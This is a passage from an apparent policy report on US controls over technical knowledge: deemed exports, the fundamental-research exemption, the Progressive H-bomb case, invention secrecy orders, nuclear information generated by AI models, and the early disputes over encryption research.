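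In each of these cases, a crate, a file or a professor's luggage also crossed a border. Customs does not inspect conversations inside the United States. A few well-known cases cannot show how often unlicensed conversations happen, but they suggest that the government seldom learns of one on its own and that compliance depends heavily on employers policing themselves.

### Whether nationality is a good measure of risk

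In its archived FAQs, BIS justifies the deemed export rule by saying that no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. The Bucy report supports this by ranking active teaching above documents and products. This is a good reason to control what people teach each other at work, but it does not explain why a person's nationality should determine whether they may be taught.

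In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticized the passport test as too lax, because someone from a country of concern could acquire citizenship or residency in a friendlier one and then receive technology without government review. The inspector general wanted BIS to use country of birth instead. BIS asked for public comment on the idea in 2005, and universities and companies objected in large numbers. They expected many more licence applications and feared that talented researchers would go elsewhere. BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006, reasoning that the allegiance a person has chosen matters more than where that person was born.

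BIS had the stronger argument. A birthplace rule would have covered the scientist in Ohio, but it would also have covered someone who left Tehran as a baby, and it would have missed a Canadian-born engineer whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last year. The inspector general was still right that people can escape the current rule by changing their residency, and a patient government placing people abroad would not find a second passport a great obstacle.

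The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, appointed by Commerce and chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, concluded in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and needed replacing. It wanted controls on fewer technologies and easier treatment for organisations with a good record. But it also wanted officials to look more closely at individuals, considering their birthplace, earlier residence, and past and present activities as well as their citizenship. BIS asked for comments on this broader test in 2008 but did not adopt it, and in 2016 it wrote the most-recent-country rule into the regulations. Four commenters on the 2016 rule raised problems with deemed exports, particularly that it is hard to establish whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed that they had a point but said the issues were too complex to resolve in that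 rule.

The strongest defence of the passport test is that the engineer can apply it, because she can find out her colleague's citizenship but cannot investigate his loyalties. Once her firm applies for a licence, BIS looks at his jobs, publications and military service. So nationality mainly determines whom the government examines, and the person's record can then influence the licensing decision. This is more reasonable than relying on nationality alone, though it does nothing about the people who are never examined, including every American citizen.

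The ITAR takes an employee's earlier citizenships into account, which has caused more trouble with allies. Canadian, European and Australian firms that use American military technology may break their own countries' discrimination laws by asking employees where they come from. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls* (2010) reports that the State Department had acknowledged that its policy raised human rights issues. The department has since moved towards asking about an employee's current contacts with other countries. The EAR's deemed reexport exemption uses a similar test, under which regular travel to an embargoed country or a salary from one counts against the employee, and nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". This approach is closer to what the 2007 committee wanted, but it leaves the investigation to the employer, who has an interest in clearing the employee.

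The US government also disregarded nationality in October 2022, when it exempted certain deemed exports from its new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for China. If those controls require an American company to get a licence to send chip technology to Shanghai, they do not require one to explain the same technology to a Chinese engineer in California. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* summarises a later review of the policy by an inspector general.

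## The exemption for open research and published information

A Chinese doctoral student can work for years in an American optics laboratory without anyone applying for a deemed export licence, even though thermal cameras are on the control lists, because most of what she learns there comes from open research. The Commerce and State Departments exempt information that is already public, and they largely exempt the results of research that scientists are free to publish. The exemption took its present form after a dispute in the early 1980s between the Pentagon and scientists working on lasers and infrared light.

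### A conference in San Diego

In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers met in San Diego. According to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, the Commerce Department sent the society's officers a telegram the night before, warning that some of the talks might break export rules. In the morning Defense Department officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether their papers had been cleared. One engineer said nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but the penalties were frightening enough.

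Reports differ on how many papers the speakers withdrew. Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. effort to protect research may kill it off, scientists fear*, reported more than 90 out of some 500, while Physics Today counted more than 150 out of 626. None of the papers was classified. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, said the action had averted "a significant security disaster", because four Russians were attending. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts who lost two talks, told the reporters that everything in them was in the open literature or came from his own experiment. The second part of his defence was harder to judge, because a new experimental result is not yet public. The rules had to settle whether an intention to publish was enough to exempt it.

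The Pentagon was not consistent either. The following February, an Army scientist withdrew a paper on fibre optics for missiles from a meeting in New Orleans after an Army command called the subject sensitive. The other speakers also withdrew, and the organisers cancelled the session. Yet the command never complained about Hughes Aircraft displaying its own optical fibre system, which could be used in an anti-tank missile, in the meeting's exhibit hall.

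### The Corson panel's four criteria

The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a study of the wider problem, which the National Academies published that autumn as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the study panel. He wrote in *Physics Today* that its members included a former director of the National Security Agency, four executives of high-technology companies and several present or former members of the Defense Science Board, the body behind the Bucy report.

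The panel heard from intelligence officials and accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology. But it found a strong consensus that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. On campus, the panel worried most about the know-how a visitor gains by working on a research project for a long time, which is close to what Bucy had found in industry. It weighed this risk against the harms of control, such as slower science and fewer good students, and preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

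The panel recommended no restriction of any kind on access or communication in university research, basic or applied, unless the research involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
2. The technology has direct military applications that one can identify, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of processing or production.
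3. Transferring the technology would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about the technology, or the friendly countries that could also supply it have controls as secure as the American ones.

Research stays open if the technology fails any one of the four criteria. For example, university research on thinning the plates of a thermal camera involves a production technique and might soon help an army. But if laboratories in a friendly country with lax controls understand the method equally well, an American restriction would delay nobody, and the fourth criterion rules it out. The test's weakness is that the panel put no numbers on "rapidly", "short" or "significant". Officials who wanted to restrict a field could probably argue that it meets the first three criteria. That would be harder with the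 fourth, since it depends on what foreign laboratories already know.

Research that met the criteria was not automatically classified. The National Academies panel wanted officials to consider classifying government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It called the few remaining cases gray areas and allowed written agreements for them with two kinds of restriction. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project it supported, though not from classrooms or buildings. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when they went to the publisher and take 60 days to seek changes, but it could not order any. The panel said officials should not use the EAR or the ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research. It had also looked at the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, which ran to about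 700 pages. Part of it was classified, so some exporters could not read what they were supposed to protect.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

The White House took three years to settle its policy. An interagency group met up to three times a week in early 1983 and wrote seven drafts, none of which won full agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reported that in April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optical society, in Washington.

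In September 1985, President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production, whose results people ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons. So it does not matter much whether the work has a practical purpose. A chemist trying to make a better battery is doing fundamental research if chemists normally publish that kind of work.

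The directive allowed only two categories, unrestricted and classified. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security required control of federally funded work, the agency was to classify it. An agency had to decide whether to classify before it awarded a grant, and to review its grants periodically afterwards. This was more generous to universities than the Corson panel had been, because it left no gray areas. It also shifted the decision from researchers to officials. In San Diego, speakers had to work out in a hotel room whether their own unclassified papers were illegal. Under the directive, an official has to review a project and decide, normally before the work starts, and a university that won't do classified research can refuse the money.

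But Reagan was instructing agencies, and a President cannot override an Act of Congress by directive. Reagan did not try to. The directive's closing sentence forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which likely include the statutes behind the ITAR and the EAR. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this phrase a loophole. The article cited a cover memorandum, sent to Cabinet officers with the directive, emphasising that agencies could still use such statutes to control unclassified information.

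The clause mattered later, when Congress removed all satellites from the Commerce Department's control, including research satellites, their scientific instruments and the related data, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Scientists working on satellite instruments then came under the stricter arms rules, even though nobody had revoked NSDD-189. Anyone accused of an illegal export therefore has to rely on the protection in the regulations, not on the directive.

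### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR, in eCFR's *Published*, exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. This can be through a journal that anyone may subscribe to, an open library, a conference that the interested public can attend, or a public website. An author can also send a manuscript to editors and reviewers in any country if she intends it to become public once the journal accepts it, so a referee in Beijing can read a paper on infrared detectors before it is published.

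The section does not require the author to ask the government before publishing. So although the engineer needs a licence to explain her unpublished plate-thinning settings to the German at the next desk, she seems not to need one to post them for the whole world, though her employer would object. The rule makes more sense as a decision to stay out of public discussion and control only private transfers than as a way of keeping the settings from a rival.

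Two kinds of published material stay under the EAR: some encryption software, and computer files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm or its frame. Stony Brook University warns its staff that sending even public information to an embargoed country may need a licence under separate sanctions rules. It is less clear whether an AI system's answer counts as published, since it may reach only one user.

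### What research stays open, and what closes it

Suppose the engineer leaves her firm for a university laboratory, looks for a better way to thin the plates, and plans to publish what she finds. Section 734.8 of the EAR, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts technology that arises during such research as well as the final results, so she can discuss an unfinished method with a Chinese student before the paper comes out. She counts as intending to publish something if she is free to publish it without restriction. The exemption therefore also seems to cover minor lab techniques that researchers usually leave out of papers.

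If she or the university decides to keep a result proprietary, the result comes under the EAR from then on. If a company pays for the work and can veto publication, the results are never exempt. Results can stay exempt if a sponsor reads the manuscript only to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets, or if the university temporarily delays the paper to protect a patent.

Government contracts can have the same effect. The regulation gives examples of national security controls that suspend the exemption: a government right to withhold permission to publish, limits on showing drafts to people who are not US citizens, and limits on who may take part in the research. A contract clause that keeps foreign students off a project therefore does more than shut them out. While it applies, the results are outside the exemption, and a professor who tells a foreign student about them in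 the corridor may be making a deemed export. Once the restrictions expire and she is free to publish, the exemption returns. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist, or that the government may classify things, does not count as a restriction. (A campus address is no protection on its own, as Roth found with his Air Force contract.)

The exemption covers the results of the research but not the information that goes into it. The engineer's old firm might lend the laboratory its controlled recipe for sealing the array. The recipe remains controlled even if every result of the project is published in a journal, and she may need a licence before she shows it to the student. Requiring a licence for the results would protect very little because they will soon be available to everyone, but the firm never meant to publish its recipe. Without this limit, a company could send its know-how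 abroad through a cooperative professor.

Equipment also stays controlled, because the section exempts only technology and software. A university that ships a listed camera to a field station abroad needs whatever licence a company would need.

### The narrower rule for arms

Section 120.34 of the ITAR, reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, treats fundamental research as one kind of public domain information. The research must take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States, so the same experiment in a company laboratory or at a university in Munich does not qualify. The EAR definition has no such limit, though the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells the university's staff that the exclusion does not cover research outside the country.

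The rules on publication are also tighter. A conference puts information in the public domain only if it takes place in the United States, and the clause on public release "in any form" applies only after the responsible government department has approved the release. On a plain reading, the engineer cannot put her rifle sight drawings in the public domain just by posting them on a website. Helping a foreign weapons designer is a defense service, so it remains controlled even if she uses only information in the public domain.

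### The Dutch dispute over a flu virus

American courts have rarely had to decide what counts as fundamental research. A Dutch court did in 2013, under European Union law, which also exempts basic research from export licensing but defines it differently.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. This could take as few as five mutations. He announced the work in Malta in September 2011 and submitted it to the American journal *Science*. That December, an American advisory board, whose advice was not binding, recommended publishing the work only without the crucial details. It reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after studying the findings more closely. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no law for the purpose,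 so they turned to export control, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

The Dutch government told parliament that European rules required a licence to export listed viruses or detailed information on how to develop or make them. Fouchier's manuscript contained such information and was going to a journal in the United States. He replied that his study was basic research and that his methods were already well known. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", he said in April 2012, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Later that month he applied under protest, because publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence on April 27, and the paper came out in June.

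Erasmus then sued over the principle, and in September 2013 the district court sided with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), relying on a report by ScienceInsider, gives the court's three reasons. The court found that the work went beyond basic research because making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". It also said that courts should read exceptions strictly, or the regulation would mean little, and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic.

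The Amsterdam appeal court set the ruling aside in the summer of 2015. (Arms Control Law dates the decision to July 15, and a slide presentation published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, to June 22.) The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing left to sue over because it had received its licence. They did not decide whether the work was basic research, or whether the government could require a licence for a manuscript. The Dutch government told parliament that the ruling left its control system in place. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, thought scientists would keep applying for licences, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying.

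The district court's strongest reason would matter little under American export rules. Under NSDD-189 and the EAR, the exemption depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish this kind of work and whether anyone has accepted restrictions on it. Applied research can qualify, so a practical goal does not decide the question. Fouchier would have had a good case for exemption under the EAR, and officials worried about his methods would have needed some other tool. The American test is easier to apply than the Dutch one because restrictions in a contract are easier to identify than a scientist's motives. Fouchier had described the work both as basic science and as useful for vaccines, and van der Bruggen doubted that fundamental research still existed in the life sciences. But the American test does not depend on how dangerous the result is, so a method for making a flu virus spread better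 passes it in the same way as a method for dating pottery.

### Reaffirmed, and under pressure

Later administrations kept NSDD-189. Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, reaffirmed it in a 2001 letter, which is available on COGR's website. The Department of Defense issued guidance on research contracts in *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), and followed it in May 2010 with a memorandum meant to ensure that its offices did not restrict the results of fundamental research, with limited exceptions, as UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* explains. The repeated guidance suggests that some contracting offices were not following the policy.

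More recently, the debate has focused on China and the terms of federal funding. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 directed agencies to protect American research from misappropriation while keeping it open, and the Biden administration wrote guidance to carry it out. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) lists the measures that followed. Public discussion often fails to distinguish the measures that are in force from those that are not.

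| Measure | Status in March 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation award rules | In force | Restrict awards to people and institutions associated with "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes, and require security training |
| Education Department portal | In use since the start of 2026 | Collects universities' reports of large foreign gifts and contracts |
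| Pentagon research security initiatives, January 2026 | Announced | Strengthen the security measures that apply to fundamental research |
| BIOSECURE Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Enacted | Bars grant recipients from using designated biotechnology companies' equipment or services in federal work, with five years' grace for existing contracts |
| Amendment to the same defence act | Not enacted | Would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left, and report later work with designated foreign bodies |
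| Protecting American Research and Talent Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Would bar federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign bodies, including any Chinese university that does defence research |

None of these measures changes the text of the exemption in the EAR or the ITAR, but they can reduce the research it covers, because coverage depends on what researchers agree to. If the Pentagon's new security terms restrict who may join a project or require approval before publication, the project's results fall outside the exemption while those terms apply. A requirement only to disclose foreign gifts would not affect the exemption, so a university needs to read the terms of each award to know whether its research is exempt.

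The case for going further rests mostly on collaboration. Reports from House committees describe joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships through which, they argue, China's military gains from research that American taxpayers fund. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. According to their letters, about 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were written with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. No court has tested these allegations. The papers are public, so if the collaboration did harm, most of it presumably came from what the partners taught each other.

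The exemption covers know-how that researchers are free to publish but never do. The usual defence, that a licence cannot protect what everyone will soon read, does not justify exempting this know-how. Both Bucy and Corson thought that working alongside someone taught more than reading their papers. Reagan's directive itself warned that a more serious problem might develop as universities worked more closely with industry.

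Universities can answer that the Corson panel knew all this and still recommended openness for nearly everything, because American science depends on attracting able people from abroad. They made a similar argument when they defeated the birthplace rule in 2006. COGR holds that the government should classify research that needs protecting. Classification works better for findings than for skills, since officials can rarely tell in advance which skills a project will teach.

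For gray areas, the panel offered a compromise in which the government could keep certain foreign nationals off a supported project if the technology met all four criteria. The 2025 bill would instead restrict funding according to the foreign partner, regardless of the subject. It would cut off federal money for joint work on distant galaxies with a Chinese university that had a defence laboratory. It would not affect a chip manufacturing project with a foreign partner outside its definition, even if the project met all of the panel's criteria.

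## Information restricted from the moment it is created

The ITAR and the EAR apply only when information goes abroad or to a foreign person. Two other American laws can apply to private discoverers before that happens. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them, no matter who produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret.

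### Restricted Data

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) repeats the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) or using it to generate energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them.

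The definition does not depend on who discovered the data or who paid for the work. Other information becomes a government secret only when an official classifies it. But if a physicist with no government connection works out something new about weapons, her notes fit the definition of Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "classified at birth". A 1979 government brief, quoted in the New York Law Journal, explained that Congress did not want sensitive information to get out before officials could assess it.

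The physicist breaks the law if she discloses the data with reason to believe that someone will use them to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, even if her listener is an American. The government can also go to court to stop her before she speaks.

The Energy Department, which now runs this system, applies it less broadly than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under its regulation, new information that fits the definition is presumptively Restricted Data until the director of its Office of Classification decides. The director considers factors such as how widely known the information is, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion or the economy. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. The department presumes that basic science and most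 information on civilian power reactors are unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified.

As an extra safeguard for private discoveries, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify them. The decision must be in writing, and neither official can delegate it. The department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal any details. This fits awkwardly with the presumption of secrecy, because the physicist's notes are presumed secret even though neither official has heard of them. Under the regulation, anyone who plans to publish material that may contain Restricted Data, including the physicist, is supposed to have the department review it first.

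The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires officials to review Restricted Data continually and to declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The data do not become public automatically after a number of years. The Defense Department must agree to declassification if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the President settles any disagreement. Officials can also move some data into related categories that remain classified, and since 2013 they have been able to move certain data back into Restricted Data.

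A leak does not declassify anything either. Under the EAR, publication generally ends control, but Restricted Data can sit on a library shelf and still be Restricted Data. People with access to the real secrets must not comment on whether such a book is accurate, since a confirmation could do more damage than the book. (The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would make the regulation expire in July 2031 unless the department extends it. The department planned to withdraw that change if it drew significant adverse comments. The statute would stay in force either way.)

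### Nuclear help for foreigners

Much of the knowledge needed to run a nuclear power station is unclassified, and the Energy Department controls its export separately under its Part 810 regulations. These work more like the ITAR and the EAR because they apply only when a foreigner is involved. According to Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy* (2015), a revision that year clarified that they also cover foreign nationals inside the United States.

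The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists the activities the rules cover, such as heavy water production, the reprocessing of spent fuel, and the transfer of technology for specially designed equipment. The rules exclude publicly available information, the results of fundamental research, and uranium mining. An American engineer can therefore give a foreign utility a published paper on reactor cooling without permission, but she may need permission to share her employer's unpublished method.

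A general authorisation lets a firm share certain technology with a listed country without applying, while a specific authorisation requires an application. As Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) explains, the list includes only countries that have a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and raise no other policy or security concerns. China and Russia have such agreements but are not on the list. When Thailand joined the list in May 2026, firms that had applied to share commercial reactor technology with Thai nationals could withdraw their applications.

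### The *Progressive* case

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined their answers with published material. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it to show that official secrecy was futile and gave Americans a false sense of security.

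According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the department received a copy of the article on February 27, with a letter from the managing editor asking it to check the technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

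Morland and his editors argued that any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that parts of the article had never appeared anywhere. It also argued more broadly that even public facts can become secret when someone selects and combines them. It said the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

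Warren accepted much of this. He pointed out that Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the magazine's other readers could have done the calculation.

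But Warren did not have to decide whether combining public facts alone can create a secret, because he also found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, had sworn that the public literature did not reveal these concepts. One of the defence's experts had used a published article by Bethe as a source. The case therefore supports the argument about assembling public facts less strongly than people often assume.

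Warren thought that building a bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, as the Bucy report had said of technology in general, so the article would not let anyone build one in a basement. But he worried that it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. The small number is poor evidence that the secret was hard to discover, because the industrial requirements could explain it equally well.

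Warren's main reason for ruling against the magazine was what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might help to cause a nuclear war. This reasoning compares the worst possible outcomes without accounting for how likely they are. Almost any useful fact about nuclear weapons could fail such a test. Warren did at least have a specific manuscript to judge, and sworn statements from experts on both sides about what it would add.

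Judge Warren first offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. When they did not accept, he issued a preliminary injunction. According to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the order covered any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data. Warren believed it was the first prior restraint of its kind on an American publication.

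The injunction lasted about six months. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar material, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* then published Morland's article. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the case the only one in which a court has directly addressed born secrets. No higher court ruled on it, so Warren's decision does not bind other judges.

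The way the case ended shows a practical problem with the government's broader argument. If a secret consists of facts that are already public, anyone with enough skill and patience can assemble it again. An order against one writer does not stop others from doing so, and they can learn from a well-publicised lawsuit that there is something to find.

The department's current regulation nevertheless applies the idea in two ways. Officials can classify a statement by "association" when two or more harmless facts together reveal something sensitive, such as a lorry's route in one document and its cargo in another. They can also classify by "compilation" when someone has collected so many unclassified pieces, or arranged them so well, that the collection is worth protecting although no single piece is.

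### Nuclear information from AI models

AI models are good at combining facts from scattered sources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this ability among those that could in theory increase nuclear risks, because it might help adversaries discover vulnerabilities. The Forum describes the list as preliminary.

No court has decided whether nuclear information that a model generates is Restricted Data, and the Energy Department does not appear to have taken a public position. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that instructions for building a nuclear weapon could well be Restricted Data even if a model assembled them from public sources. It adds that the model's weights might themselves be born secret if anyone can download them and retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If a company keeps the weights private and can filter the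 model's answers, perhaps only those answers are born secret.

Zhang and Henderson's reading of the definition is plausible, since the definition covers "all data" on the subject and does not require a human author. They are less convincing on what a developer would have to know. The Act punishes disclosure by someone with reason to believe that the data will do harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risks from AI could help show this, and they note that Warren inferred the magazine's knowledge largely from how harmful the article was. But the department had read Morland's article and told his editors which law it broke. A company that warns about future models in general knows much less about a particular answer that its model has not yet given.

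Under the regulation's safeguard for private discoveries, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must personally classify any new nuclear information produced by a private company's model. That may be manageable for an occasional magazine article, but not for a service that answers millions of questions. The department could instead rely on the presumption that new information within the definition is secret, but then the company would have to recognise such information itself.

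FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had built a classifier with the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into benign and concerning ones, using a list of risk indicators from the agency. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy on more than 300 artificial prompts, but accuracy with real users may differ. A flag from the classifier does not settle whether an answer is legally Restricted Data.

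Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, though they expect that courts would demand hard evidence of the danger. Zhang and Henderson are more doubtful about secrecy. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work. They suggest that if ordinary people can soon get similar results from an AI model, it may make more sense to concentrate on later steps than on information. Phillips wanted stronger safeguards on plutonium, which a would-be bomb maker needs however good the instructions are.

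### Secrecy orders on inventions

To get a patent, an inventor must normally disclose how her invention works, and in return the government lets her stop others from using it for a limited time. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to suspend this bargain. The patent office screens applications and shows potentially sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (USPTO, 2025).

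While the order is in force, the office does not publish the application, grant the patent, or forward an international application. The order also forbids the inventor to reveal the invention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016). She may not disclose it to Americans or foreigners, even if she developed it privately with her own money.

Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* says most orders continue year after year. An inventor whose application would otherwise have succeeded can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order, for damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If the agency offers too little, she can sue. Damage may be hard to prove for a product that never reached the market.

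Most orders cover inventions that the government helped pay for. Patent officials call the rest "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest. The 2013 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013). The 2025 figures come from *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of patents, and are less authoritative than the patent office's own.

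| Fiscal year | Secrecy orders in force | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 39 |
| 2025 (latest count) | 6,543 | 18 |

The total grows because the government renews most old orders and imposes more new ones than it rescinds. In 2017, it imposed 132 and rescinded 28. John Doe orders made up about 30 percent of the new orders that year, but they are very rare compared with the hundreds of thousands of patent applications the office receives each year.

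The Federation of American Scientists thought in 2013 that John Doe orders might be especially vulnerable to challenge as prior restraints, but it knew of no such challenge. Perhaps this is because patent applicants usually want money, and the Act offers them compensation. Morland wanted to make a political point, so compensation would have been no use to him.

The patent system also gives officials a chance to review information before the public sees it, which the Atomic Energy Act does not. Every applicant has to describe the invention in writing, and the patent office can withhold the description from publication while an agency reads it. Inventors accept this because they want a patent. A company that keeps its process as a trade secret doesn't go through the office, and neither does a scientist who posts her results online. Restricted Data rules apply to both if the subject is nuclear,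 but officials may not learn of the discovery until it is public. That risk is easier to accept for nuclear weapons because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard even after the information is out.

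## The attempt to control encryption knowledge

Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. Anyone who understands a good method and owns a computer can use it, so governments have no scarce material to guard, as they do with plutonium. From the 1970s until 2000, the American government still tried to control knowledge of how encryption works, for most of that time under the rules for weapons.

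The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson panel's report, explains why officials wanted secrecy about encryption. A foreign government might learn to encrypt its messages so well that the NSA could not read them, or discover from a published paper that its existing codes were weak and replace them. American codes were vulnerable too, because they stay in use for decades. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030. But Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy about encryption could leave American businesses, which had begun to depend on electronic messages, open to sabotage.

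### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional society of electrical engineers. The society was publishing papers on cryptography and planned a symposium for the autumn, and Meyer warned that such papers might violate the ITAR. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the society circulated his letter to members without comment, and copies reached the press.

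The symposium went ahead at Cornell on October 10. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, the dispute centred on Martin Hellman and two of his students. A year earlier, Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that his agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

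The government did use its formal powers against two inventions. In 1978 the patent office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

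In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that two research proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would probably produce results whose publication would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that the two men talk to it about funding instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compared the moment to physics after Los Alamos: "Mathematicians have been free from restraint -- until now." The foundation funded both researchers anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version. MIT also said it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

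### Voluntary review

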